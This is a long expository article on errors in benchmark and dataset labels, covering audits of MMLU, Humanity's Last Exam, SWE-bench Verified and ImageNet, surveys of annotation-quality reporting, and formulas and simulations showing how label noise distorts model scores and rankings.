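An audit of a random sample can catch errors that flagging misses, because flagged and unflagged items are equally likely to be selected. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) checked MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions that developers had long used to compare language models. Fourteen experts reviewed 100 random questions from each of its 57 subjects, looking up the original source where they could. They found faults in more than 9 per cent of the sample and estimated that 6.49 per cent of questions in the whole benchmark were faulty.

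These faults include unclear questions as well as wrong answers. In virology, the worst subject, 57 of the 100 questions had a fault, and about a third had the wrong answer marked as correct. With 100 questions, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

Many of the mistakes probably arose when someone copied the questions from textbooks and websites. In some chemistry questions, the end of the question had become option A and the real option D was missing. A program that copied the page again would make the same mistake, so repeated copies would have perfect reliability despite the wrong answers.

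Errors also spread when people build new benchmarks from old ones. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) found mistakes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in later benchmarks, sometimes in many variants of one question. Two benchmarks may therefore agree on an answer only because it was copied from one to the other.

### Questions that models get wrong

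Some recent benchmarks contain only questions that leading models failed. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, is the best known. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that about 70,000 attempts produced 13,000 questions that the models failed, from which reviewers and organisers chose the final set. But a model is also marked as failing a question when its answer is right and the official answer is wrong.

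Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how strongly such a filter collects errors, using the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set, which other researchers had already relabelled. All 66 of the image classifiers in one test got 1,892 images wrong. Among those with a clear reference label, 61 per cent had a wrong published label, compared with 11.1 per cent of all images. The figures are linked by

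share wrong after filtering = share wrong before × (share of wrong labels kept/share of all labels kept).

The filter kept 3.8 per cent of all images, so it must have kept about 21 per cent of the mislabelled images but only 1.7 per cent of the correctly labelled ones. A later check by people may remove some of the mislabelled images. For ImageNet-A, annotators picked out clear images after the filter, and the dataset's estimated error rate is 10 per cent, no higher than ImageNet's.

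Estimates of the error rate in Humanity's Last Exam vary with the method. The research organisation FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis of published literature and judged about 29 per cent of the chemistry and biology answers incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's organisers then reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and put expert disagreement at about 18 per cent. For the health questions, the rate would have been 25 per cent if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question.

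In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They approved 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some corrections changed only the worked solution, which does not affect a model's score, so the 73 per cent of questions that were corrected or left uncertain overstates the share of wrong official answers. About half the questions that failed the first review still had valid answers. Most of the remaining answers in mathematics were plainly wrong, but in physics and engineering the reviewers usually could not decide.

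The same caution applies whenever auditors choose items because models disagree with the label. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes an audit of cybersecurity questions on which at least half the models chose the same "wrong" answer. An automated verifier marked the official answer wrong in 23.8 per cent of the flagged questions it checked and correct in 65.4 per cent. The 23.8 per cent is the share of checked flags that the verifier confirmed, and the error rate for the whole benchmark is probably much lower.

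Screening can also miss errors, as it did in ImageNet. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic language model, cites an audit of fourteen Arabic benchmarks in which language models screened the items and native speakers reviewed them. The auditors removed at most 3.1 per cent of any benchmark. That figure is low, but errors the models missed may never have reached the reviewers.

### Tests that reject correct code

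In programming benchmarks, a program often assigns the labels. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from public software projects. A model writes a solution to each, and a fixed set of tests marks it as a pass or a fail. Running the same code through the same tests in the same software environment should give the same verdict every time, so the error variance would be zero.

Many of these verdicts are nevertheless wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The auditors found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the problems.

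In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution did not need. One problem requires a program to read type hints, which are notes in code about what kind of data it handles. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem does not mention, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In 18.8 per cent, the tests were too wide and checked for features that were not requested. One problem describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two other bugs. Another 5.1 per cent had other faults.

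Running such a test again, or taking a majority of a hundred runs, only repeats the mistake, so agreement between runs doesn't reveal it. This is a practical example of the dataset with fixed errors. Someone has to read the problem, the test and the rejected code to find the mistake.

OpenAI audited only problems that its model often failed, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems it found make up at least 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500 problems. Tests can also accept wrong solutions. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes how researchers added many new inputs to the tests of HumanEval, an older programming benchmark, and found wrong solutions that the original tests had accepted.

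In 2024, three experts independently reviewed every SWE-bench Verified problem to remove faults like these. The 2026 audit used more reviewers, which may explain part of what the experts missed. If each reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a fault, at least one of three will notice it 66 per cent of the time, and at least one of six 88 per cent of the time. The 2026 auditors also had models' failed solutions, which can make an unreasonable test much easier to spot.

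### How reliable are the reference labels?

Auditors also make mistakes, and their mistakes matter most when few labels are wrong. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 labels are wrong, and that auditors miss 10 per cent of the wrong labels and reject 5 per cent of the correct ones. They will catch 90 real errors and mark 95 correct labels as wrong. They will therefore report an error rate of 9.25 per cent instead of 5, and more than half of the labels they report as wrong will be correct.

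Agreement among auditors varies by subject. Gema and colleagues had three annotators check questions from five MMLU subjects for errors. Cohen's kappa was 1.0 for formal logic and 0.95 for college chemistry, but 0.67 for virology and 0.64 for human sexuality. The experts who reviewed ImageNet in 2021 agreed on 77 per cent of images before they discussed the rest.

ImageNet offers a better test, because separate teams have relabelled its whole validation set. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent effort, in which seven trained annotators drew boxes around the noticeable objects in each image, and reports that about 12 per cent of the original labels were wrong. An earlier team had asked people to accept or reject categories that models proposed. Guo compared the two sets of new labels and calculated error rates of 11.1 and 15.7 per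 cent for the original labels. The two sets gave the same verdict on the original label for 86 per cent of images.

Much of that agreement would be expected by chance, because both teams accept most labels. Correcting for this gives a kappa of only about 0.40. The figures also imply that about 6 per cent of the labels are rejected by both teams and about 20 per cent by at least one. The two teams would therefore give a dataset owner fairly similar error rates but very different lists of labels to fix.

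Audits' results differ partly because their rules about what to label differ. Volkov and colleagues found several correct categories in 33.3 per cent of images, compared with 11 to 22 per cent in earlier audits. At first they asked annotators to mark every visible object, but the labels depended on how hard each person looked. They also kept a shared table of category definitions, which makes annotators more consistent. As they acknowledge, a wrong definition affects every image in its category, and annotators who follow it will agree with one another.

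When a language model disagreed with the annotators on difficult images, they changed their minds and accepted or added its answer in about half the cases. Models can evidently help find mistakes, but their suggestions may also sway the people checking them. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as evidence when they revised Humanity's Last Exam, although experts made the final decisions. Some of the models' higher scores on the corrected version could come from the influence of those answers on the experts.

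Some audits check labels against models' answers. Land and Bikel collected answers from 114 models to nearly 21,000 benchmark questions, and flagged those on which stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to match the official answer. They report that 81 per cent of the flagged items were mislabelled or had no clear answer, compared with 3 per cent of the rest. But another model assigned most of those verdicts by combining the judgements of several strong models. If strong models share a mistake, this method can flag a correct answer and then count it as an error. Land and Bikel also inspected flagged items by hand, and some errors are obvious, such as an official answer that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan.

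Verdicts also change with the choice of model. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports an audit of HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. One model confirmed 191 errors in the test set, but a majority vote that included two other models upheld only 118. For ImageNet-A, Guo compared two models with a person who labelled a sample without seeing the published labels. The person's labels implied an error rate of 10 per cent, while the models found 4 per cent and missed most of the errors the person found.

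*Data Annotation as Measurement* treats expert labels as stand-ins for a truth that may be unknown or disputed. It adds that some errors are still clear. A photograph of a tree labelled "strawberry" is wrong even if nobody knows the species. For less obvious cases, outside evidence is more useful than another opinion. Volkov and colleagues changed one label from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder", which looks nearly identical, after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

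Auditors can measure their own errors. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes an audit of word-meaning labels in which models flagged doubtful cases and at least two of three experts had to agree on the outcome. It suggests two additions that would suit most audits. Experts could review a random sample of unflagged items to estimate how many errors the models missed, and they could review some items again without the models' suggestions to see how much the suggestions had influenced them.

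## Surveys of what dataset builders check

Most dataset builders do not report how many of their labels are wrong. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets. People wrote or labelled the data in 298 of them and only checked it in another 16. Of the papers with human annotators, 52 per cent reported agreement between annotators, but only 18 per cent reported an error rate.

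| Check | What it can reveal | Papers reporting it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | Labels that depend on who gives them | 52 |
| Validation of finished labels | Labels that a checker rejects | 41 |
| Pilot study | Unclear instructions, before the main work starts | 22 |
| Error rate | The share of final labels that are wrong | 18 |
| Control questions | Annotators who miss known answers | 9 |

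Readers can learn little from many of the agreement figures. About half the papers that reported agreement gave the number without interpreting it, and some described values below 0.3 as reasonable. Klie and colleagues found no confidence intervals for agreement, and could not calculate any themselves because they lacked the individual labels. When builders measured agreement on only part of a dataset, about half the figures came from 200 items or fewer. For two annotators and two equally common labels, a kappa of 0.80 from 200 items has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.72 to 0.88.

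Error rates have the same weakness. The median reported rate was 6 per cent, and the median sample was 200 items. If 12 labels out of 200 are wrong, the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 10 per cent. Klie and colleagues recommend checking at least 500 items.

A larger sample does not solve every problem, however. The builders of TACRED, a dataset of relationships mentioned in text, inspected 300 items and estimated an error rate of about 6.7 per cent. Another team later inspected the data in full and found 23.9 per cent. Chance would move an estimate from 300 random items by only about 3 percentage points either way, which is too little to explain the gap, although Klie and colleagues present it as a warning about small samples. Either the 300 items were unusually easy or the two teams counted different things as errors.

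Klie and colleagues also graded each paper's quality management. They rated about 25 per cent excellent, 45 per cent sufficient and 30 per cent "subpar", meaning the paper reported no real check beyond, at most, combining several labels. The field as a whole probably does worse, because the papers came from leading conferences and a volunteer-run website that favours popular datasets. The site listed only 172 of the 622 datasets mentioned in a random sample of conference papers.

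### Why teams aim for high agreement

Researchers often aim for high agreement without believing it proves their labels are good. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Emma Harvey, Allison Koenecke and René Kizilcec reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers in late 2025. Seven of the ten had calculated agreement. Four said high agreement does not necessarily mean the labels are correct, but three of those four had calculated it.

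One reason is convenience, since measuring agreement requires only a second label for each item, not a correct answer. Another is that the interviewees often felt they needed high agreement for outsiders to accept their labels as valid. One interviewee described "a gap between what is publishable" and what researchers ought to be doing.

This pressure can change the data. One interviewee's team was labelling gender stereotypes in trial transcripts, where people often interrupt each other. The team chose to label longer stretches of text to increase agreement. This made the labels more reliable but a less accurate record of what the court had heard, because a stereotype repeated three times in one exchange then counted only once. The interviewee thought that repetition made the stereotype more powerful.

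The figure of seven out of ten cannot show how common such choices are in the profession. Harvey and colleagues interviewed only ten researchers, all in North America, half of whom had worked on legal texts, and they deliberately approached people with varied experience and opinions. The interviews are better evidence of how teams make decisions, which published papers seldom describe.

### Five sources of bad labels

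Harvey and colleagues argue that a team should find out why a label is bad before trying to fix it. They distinguish five sources of problems, illustrated here mostly with examples from toxicity labelling.

| Source | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error: the annotator did not follow the instructions | A tired annotator overlooks a threat | Retrain, give feedback to or remove annotators |
| Ambiguity: the instructions leave the answer open | The guidelines do not mention sarcasm | Improve the instructions or the categories |
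| Impossibility: the item contains too little information | A comment replies to a post that the annotator cannot see | Prepare the data differently or remove the item |
| Subjectivity: the answer depends on personal values or beliefs | Annotators differ over whether a joke is offensive | Improve the instructions or the categories |
| Identity: the annotator is not from the intended population | A language model answers a question about human preferences | Remove that annotator's labels |

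Choosing the wrong remedy can be unfair as well as wasteful. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of managers who treated labels with low agreement as errors and refused to pay the annotators. If an unclear guideline caused the low agreement, new annotators would presumably have disagreed just as much.

The remedy for subjectivity, better instructions, is the least convincing of the five. Instructions can tell annotators whose standard to apply, which suits a company enforcing its own rules on offensive jokes. But they would remove the differences that a dataset of people's reactions to those jokes is meant to record. Three interviewees needed a single label even for items they believed were genuinely ambiguous.

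The sources can also be hard to tell apart. Harvey and colleagues suggest adding a "cannot be labelled" option to separate impossible items from ambiguous instructions, although some annotators may use it to avoid hard work. To separate ambiguity from subjectivity, they suggest asking annotators to label items again, but the relabelling experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues did not confirm that self-agreement distinguishes the two.

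### How rarely anyone reports self-agreement

In September 2022, Abercrombie and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language technology papers, for work on self-agreement. The search returned 138 publications, of which 56 were on self-agreement. That is about 0.07 per cent of the archive's more than 80,000 papers.

Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that the check is irrelevant to many of the 80,000 papers. Klie and colleagues' figures allow a rough correction. In their random sample of 500 conference papers, 132 introduced a dataset, and about half of the dataset papers in their main review involved people. If the same proportions held across the archive, about 11,000 of its papers would contain human-made datasets, and 56 would be 0.5 per cent of those. The archive is older and more varied than the sample, and a keyword search can miss papers that describe the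 check in other words. Even if the true figure were several times higher, though, self-agreement checks would still be rare.

More than half of the 56 papers with repeated labels concern machine translation, and 13 are reports from a single series of translation workshops and conferences. The papers usually cite quality control or annotator consistency as the reason for repeating labels, and none suggests that inconsistency might itself be informative.

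Few of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees had measured self-agreement. One said of checking one's own work, "I don't know that that's ever been done." Two others thought it offered something other checks did not, and one of them called it "low-hanging fruit". Reviewers of practice also tend to overlook it, and Klie and colleagues' list of quality checks omits it.

### Newer reviews

Reporting has improved since 2018, but unevenly. For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Authors reported how they recruited annotators for 90 per cent of tasks and how many items they labelled for 86 per cent. But they mentioned annotator training for only 19 per cent and released the guidelines for only 34 per cent.

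In 2022, conference organisers introduced a checklist that asks authors about their data and annotation. Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by the share of relevant details that its authors reported. The average score was rising before the checklist and rose more slowly afterwards, with no substantial jump. They suggest that the checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading. We cannot tell how scores would have changed without the checklist, because there is no comparable group of papers that didn't have one.

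Papers report less when people evaluate a model's output than when people create a dataset. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) manually reviewed 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long texts written by models. The most common number of annotators was three. Of the papers with more than one annotator, 51 per cent reported agreement. Only 22 per cent of all the papers described any procedure for ensuring the quality of the judgements, and 9 per cent reported statistical measures such as confidence. None used a power analysis, which calculates how many items a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

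These omissions matter more as researchers use human judgements to check language models that grade text. Mei and colleagues found that this practice had become more common, but saw no obvious improvement in how such studies reported their human evaluations.

The reviews' percentages are hard to compare over time because their definitions differ. Klie and colleagues found guidelines or a similar description in 60 per cent of papers, Mei and colleagues in about half, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues for 34 per cent of tasks. Klie and colleagues accepted a description of the categories or a picture of the interface, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues did not count an informal description in the main text. The lower figure therefore does not mean that authors have become less open about their guidelines.

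### Checks that never reach the paper

All these reviews rely on what papers report, which can leave out checks that dataset builders made. Eight of the ten people Harvey and colleagues interviewed had looked through a sample of labels to see whether they seemed right, but did not document or publish the results. The figure of 41 per cent for dataset papers that report validation may therefore understate how often builders look at their labels. Kunilovskaya and colleagues likewise warn against treating a missing detail as proof that nobody did the work.

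On the other hand, a reported check may be weak. Mei and colleagues gave a paper credit for any information about a criterion, adequate or not. A paper that measured agreement on 20 easy items would get the same credit as one that measured it on the whole dataset.

Reading papers for such details is itself a labelling task, and an unreliable one. One author did all the labelling for Klie and colleagues, going over the papers several times, so there is no agreement figure. Mei and colleagues measured their agreement on only five papers. They report 81 per cent agreement with a kappa of 0.51 for yes-or-no questions in one place, and 73 per cent with a kappa of 0.54 in another. Kunilovskaya and colleagues' human annotators had an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.585. Their model reached 0.606, but against labels that people had settled by discussion. It gave the same answer as individual annotators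 74.8 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the annotators matched each other (79.2 per cent).

*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) rechecked 100 labels describing the data in papers from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and found that 26 per cent were wrong, although people had already checked them. Many of the mistakes confused human-written annotations with model-generated ones.

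Such mistakes can make a rare practice look more common, as in audits of labels. If 10 per cent of papers report a certain check and reviewers misread one paper in ten at random, they will record the check in 18 per cent. A practice reported in 90 per cent of papers would be recorded in 82 per cent. Errors of this size would not erase the wide gap between reports of recruitment and reports of training, but they might erase a difference of a few percentage points between two years.

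Klie and colleagues recommend that dataset builders publish each annotator's labels, which would remove much of this guesswork. Anyone could then calculate agreement with a confidence interval and see which categories annotators confuse, both of which James asks authors to report. Measuring self-agreement and error rates would still take extra work. An unpublished check may have improved a dataset, but it doesn't help users decide how far to trust the labels.

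## Proofs and simulations of the effect on test scores

Few dataset builders publish an error rate for their labels, so users of a test set rarely know how far a model's score is from its true accuracy. For yes-or-no labels, a short formula relates the score to the true accuracy.

Let *a* be the share of items that the model answers correctly and *e* the share of labels that are wrong. The model's answer matches the label when both are right or both are wrong. If the model's errors are independent of the annotators' errors, this happens with probability *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*, which simplifies to

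measured accuracy = *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*).

When 10 per cent of the test labels are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 95 per cent scores 86 per cent, and one with a true accuracy of 90 per cent scores 82 per cent, so the gap between them shrinks from 5 percentage points to 4. A perfect model scores 90 per cent, and a model that guesses at random between two labels still scores 50 per cent.

A smaller gap takes more items to detect. If the two models' errors are also independent of each other, the models give different answers on 14 per cent of items, and only those items affect the gap. For an 80 per cent chance of finding a significant difference at the usual 5 per cent level, a test needs about 430 items with perfect labels and about 680 with the noisy ones.

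The number of items that a comparison needs rises by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2*e*)², or 1.56. When "yes" and "no" are equally common and the errors are random, (1 − 2*e*)² is the reliability of a single label, which is 0.64 here. Halving the reliability therefore roughly doubles the number of items needed.

Random errors also make a score unstable. If annotators repeatedly relabelled the same 1,000 items, the score of 86 per cent would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.95 points. The usual standard error for this score is 1.1 points, and about three-quarters of the corresponding variance comes from the labels and the rest from the choice of items. If the label errors were the same in every round, the score would not vary, but it would be equally far from the true accuracy.

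Someone who knows *e* can reverse the formula and recover the true accuracy as (score − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*). But the result depends heavily on *e*. For a score of 86 per cent, an error rate of 10 per cent gives a true accuracy of 95 per cent, and an error rate of 8 per cent gives 93. The correction also enlarges the gap between the two models and the sampling error by the same factor, so it does not make the models easier to tell apart.

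With more than two categories, a wrong answer from the model rarely matches a wrong label. If the two never match, the measured accuracy is *a*(1 − *e*), and the models score 85.5 and 81 per cent. Michelucci and Venturini (2022), in *New Metric Formulas that Include Measurement Errors in Machine Learning*, derive formulas for other common measures, including some for numerical predictions. They warn that ignoring measurement error makes models look too good. However, independent errors in yes-or-no labels lower the measured accuracy of any model that is right more than half the time. A score can be too high if the model makes the same mistakes as the annotators.

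### When the model shares the annotators' mistakes

Let *m* be the share of items on which the model and the label are both wrong. Whether or not the errors are independent,

measured accuracy = *a* − *e* + 2*m*.

The table applies this to 1,000 yes-or-no items, of which 100 have a wrong label. Model A's true accuracy is 95 per cent and model B's is 90 per cent.

| Model | Wrong labels that the model repeats | Score (%) |
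|---|---|---|
| A, independent errors | 5 | 86 |
| B, independent errors | 10 | 82 |
| B, some shared errors | 30 | 86 |
| B, many shared errors | 60 | 92 |
| B, all errors shared | 100 | 100 |

If A's errors stay independent, B scores higher than A when it repeats more than 30 of the 100 wrong labels. In general, the ranking reverses when the worse model's *m* exceeds the better model's by more than half the difference in their true accuracies. Adding more items of the same kind only makes the wrong ranking more certain.

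Models can learn such mistakes when they train on labels from the same annotators or guidelines. If the guidelines count every swear word as toxic, a model that learns this rule will outscore one that recognises friendly jokes.

*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) describes the condition for a reversal using only the items on which the two models disagree. With independent model errors, A is right and B wrong on 9.5 per cent of items, and B is right and A wrong on 4.5 per cent. If the labels are equally accurate in both groups, A is ahead on average. But if they are 90 per cent accurate where B is right and only 65 per cent where A is right, A's expected lead is 0.095 × (2 × 0.65 − 1) − 0.045 × (2 × 0.9 − 1) = −0.0075, which puts B ahead by 0.75 percentage points.

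Taking the majority of five labels raises the two label accuracies to 99 and 76 per cent and puts A ahead by about 0.6 points. Voting helps because annotators are still right more often than wrong on those items. If most of them made the same mistake as B, a majority vote would increase B's lead.

### Does agreement between annotators cap a model's score?

A model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. For numerical ratings, this follows from the attenuation formula discussed earlier, and it is also true for categories. Researchers often assume otherwise, and so treat agreement between annotators as the highest score a model can reach.

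Suppose a share *p* of annotators would say "yes" to an item. Two random annotators agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is a weighted average of *p* and 1 − *p*. A model that always gives the more common answer matches a random annotator with probability equal to the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. An average cannot exceed the larger number, so this model does at least as well as a second annotator. If *p* is 0.8, annotators agree with each other 68 per cent of the time and the model agrees with them 80 per cent of the time.

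The first formula gives the accuracy a model needs to beat the annotators. If annotators make independent errors 10 per cent of the time, they agree on 82 per cent of items. A model with independent errors scores above 82 per cent exactly when its true accuracy is above 90 per cent, which is the annotators' own accuracy.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the claim in papers, university lectures and a popular textbook's slides. The claim has affected which datasets researchers build. In 2015, the creators of a new word-similarity dataset justified it partly by saying that programs had reached the agreement ceiling on older ones such as WordSim-353. But a review two years later found 20 systems, in six papers, that scored above the agreement between annotators.

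To show how this happens, Richie and colleagues simulated two annotators whose probability of saying "yes" rose with a single number attached to each item. Each annotator labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. A simple statistical model trained on the 1,000 labels then labelled the test items. Over 100 runs, its average F1 score against the annotators was 0.67, compared with 0.58 between the annotators. The average kappa was 0.35 between the model and the annotators, and 0.16 between the annotators.

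The model did better because it learned the general pattern from many noisy labels and applied it consistently. Both simulated annotators followed the same rule, so they could equally represent one person labelling twice. Self-agreement therefore does not set an upper limit on a model's score either.

In further simulations, the model often beat the annotators even when one was more inclined than the other to say "yes". It did worse than them when they relied heavily on information that the model did not have. The simulations show that a model's score can exceed the agreement between annotators. They do not show how often real models do so, because the simulated model had the same mathematical form as the simulated annotators. Low agreement is still a useful warning of a low model score, since agreement and the model's score had a correlation of 0.48 across the runs of the first simulation.

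Random label errors put a ceiling on test scores. With an error rate of 10 per cent, a perfect model scores 90 per cent, and a higher score on a large test suggests that the model has learned the annotators' mistakes. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) uses simulated annotators to estimate the highest score a dataset can support. It concludes that a popular dataset for detecting controversial topics is too small to tell the best methods apart at the current level of annotator agreement.

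The ceiling also depends on which labels the model is scored against. A majority vote of three would reduce the 10 per cent of random errors to 2.8 per cent, so a perfect model would score 97.2 per cent. A model therefore looks better than it is when its score on majority labels is compared with the agreement between individual annotators.

Some researchers want to use human labels to show that a model is better than people. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves a lower limit on a model's true accuracy, and treats accuracy on aggregated human labels as a special case. For yes-or-no labels, the formula with *m* shows that a score can serve as a lower limit only if the model repeats no more than half of the wrong labels. In the table, B's true accuracy is 90 per cent. Its score is below that when it repeats 30 of the wrong labels and above it when it repeats 60.

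### One label on each of many items

A dataset builder with money for 3,000 labels could label 3,000 items once or 1,000 items three times. Dorner and Hardt proved that labeling more items once is better for finding out which of two yes-or-no classifiers is more accurate, if the budget is large enough and certain assumptions hold. This is true even though majority votes are more reliable than single labels.

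In the running example, taking the majority of three labels per item reduces the label error rate from 10 to 2.8 per cent and widens the expected gap between A and B from 4 points to 4.7. But 300 labels then cover 100 items instead of 300, which makes the standard error of the gap about 1.7 times as large. If a coin toss settles ties, the better model comes out ahead about 97 per cent of the time with single labels and about 90 per cent with majorities of three.

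Even when labels are noisier, tripling the number of items helps more than taking a majority of three labels per item. The majority widens the expected gap by at most a factor of 1.5, when the labels are close to coin tosses. Tripling the number of items shrinks the gap's standard error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73.

This comparison suggests the result but does not prove it, because choosing the worse model is a rare event on a large test, and standard errors describe rare events poorly. Dorner and Hardt so used Cramér's theorem, which gives how fast the probability of such an event falls as the sample grows. On each item, A either gains a point on B, loses one or ties. If these outcomes have probabilities *x*, *y* and *z*, each additional item on a large test multiplies the probability of choosing the worse model by about 2√(*xy*) + *z*.

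In the example, the three probabilities with single labels are 0.09, 0.05 and 0.86, which give a factor of 0.9942. With majorities of three, the factor is 0.9918, a larger reduction per item, but each item uses three labels. For a budget of 1,000 labels, the theorem limits the probability of choosing the worse model to 0.3 per cent with single labels and 6.4 per cent with majorities of three. The main part of the proof shows that this limit falls faster with single labels as the budget grows, for every label accuracy and every number of votes.

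The theorem covers only sufficiently large budgets. For smaller ones, Dorner and Hardt calculated exact probabilities for more than four billion combinations of accuracies and budgets, and single labels were better in every case. They conjecture that this holds for every budget.

The proof assumes that each label comes from a new, randomly chosen annotator, who is more likely to be right than wrong on every item. The correct answer is the one a majority of the whole annotator pool would give. Labels must also be at least as accurate on items that only the better model gets right as on items that only the worse model gets right. Differences in difficulty between items must not make voting much less effective on items the better model gets wrong.

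Unlabelled items also have to be cheap. In the running example, three labels per item become the better choice once an unlabelled item costs about four times as much as a label. Comments from a website cost almost nothing, but an exam question that an expert has to write could easily exceed that ratio.

Dorner and Hardt make an exception for test builders who care more about a model's exact accuracy than about how it ranks against others. With single labels, the model scores 86 per cent when its true accuracy is 95, and a dataset with one label per item gives no way to estimate the error rate. Dorner and Hardt recommend first collecting several labels for a small sample, to find unclear instructions. If the builder also keeps that sample for measuring reliability, users get some idea of how much noise the full test contains.

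### Simulations that favour many annotators per item

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) give nearly the opposite advice. They found that even five to ten ratings per item are too few for many common measures, and that as many as 100 can be worthwhile.

Homan and colleagues fitted a simulator to real ratings, including toxicity ratings from five people for each of 107,620 social media comments. For each item, the simulator produces *K* human ratings and *K* answers from each of two models. The good model's answers follow the same distribution as the human ratings, while the other model's answers follow a randomly distorted version of it. They then checked whether a significance test could tell the two models apart.

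One of the main measures is the distance between an item's average human rating and the average of the model's answers to it, averaged over all items. On this measure, a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 ratings per item to find a significant difference, or 25,000 ratings in total, which is far more than most test sets contain.

For example, suppose that human ratings of each item follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The good model's answers have the same distribution, and the worse model's are 0.3 points higher on average. With one rating and one answer per item, the good model's average distance from the human rating is 1.13 points and the worse model's is 1.15. Nearly all of that distance comes from comparing one random draw with another. Averaging 25 ratings and 25 answers per item reduces the distances to 0.23 and 0.34, which makes the worse model's flaw much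 easier to see.

In this set-up, increasing *K* removes noise from the models' answers as well as from the human ratings. Dorner and Hardt assume a classifier that gives one fixed answer per item, so extra labels can improve only the human ratings.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended the simulations to categories and found that the best design depends mainly on the measure. Accuracy compares the most common human answer with the model's most common answer. Total variation compares how often people and the model give each answer. If 60 per cent of people answer "toxic" and the model answers "toxic" 50 per cent of the time, the total variation is 0.10. The table gives the smallest budget tried that produced a significant difference, and the number of labels per item that worked best with it.

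| Dataset | Categories | Accuracy: total labels | Accuracy: labels per item | Total variation: total labels | Total variation: labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2 | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 3 | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive texts (D3code) | 2 | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, question 1 | 5 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, question 3 | 12 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

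When models were compared by accuracy, one or two labels per item were best on four of the five datasets, which fits Dorner and Hardt's theorem. With a total of 2,500 labels on the toxic comments, the better model had the higher accuracy in 86 per cent of simulations with one label per item, 65 per cent with ten and 23 per cent with 250. With 250 labels per item there were only ten items, so the models probably tied in many of the remaining simulations.

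The exception is the question with twelve categories. In simulations where one category was more common than the others, the number of labels per item that was best for accuracy also rose, from 1 with two categories to 80 with twelve. Dorner and Hardt leave open what happens with more than two categories, and these results suggest that their advice may not apply there. However, the simulated models also gave several answers per item, so the simulations don't test that advice directly.

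The figures for total variation need more caution. A budget of 1,000 labels with 120 per comment covers only eight comments, and a budget of 250 with 240 per tweet covers one. So few items are enough in the simulator because it distorts the worse model's answers at random. A real model may fail only on sarcasm or on one dialect, and a test with eight comments could easily miss those failures. Pandita and colleagues did not check their recommendations on newly collected data because the labels would have cost too much.

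In their summary of the work, *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) recommend more items for comparing a model with the majority answer, and more raters for capturing the range of opinion. They call extra raters the only way to capture that range. This is true if the goal is to learn how opinion divides on a particular item, because one label cannot show a 60–40 split.

Single labels can rank models on how well they predict the range of opinion, provided that the models state probabilities. Suppose that 70 per cent of people would call a comment toxic and a model states a probability of *f* that a person would do so. The average squared difference between *f* and one random person's label, coded as 1 for toxic and 0 otherwise, is (*f* − 0.7)² + 0.21. The 0.21 is the same for every model, so the model with the lowest average over many comments is the one whose probabilities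 are closest to the human shares.

### The same people on many items

These simulations treat every label as if it came from a different person. In real datasets, one annotator labels many items, so a strict annotator affects all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) resampled real labels in ways that keep each annotator's labels together.

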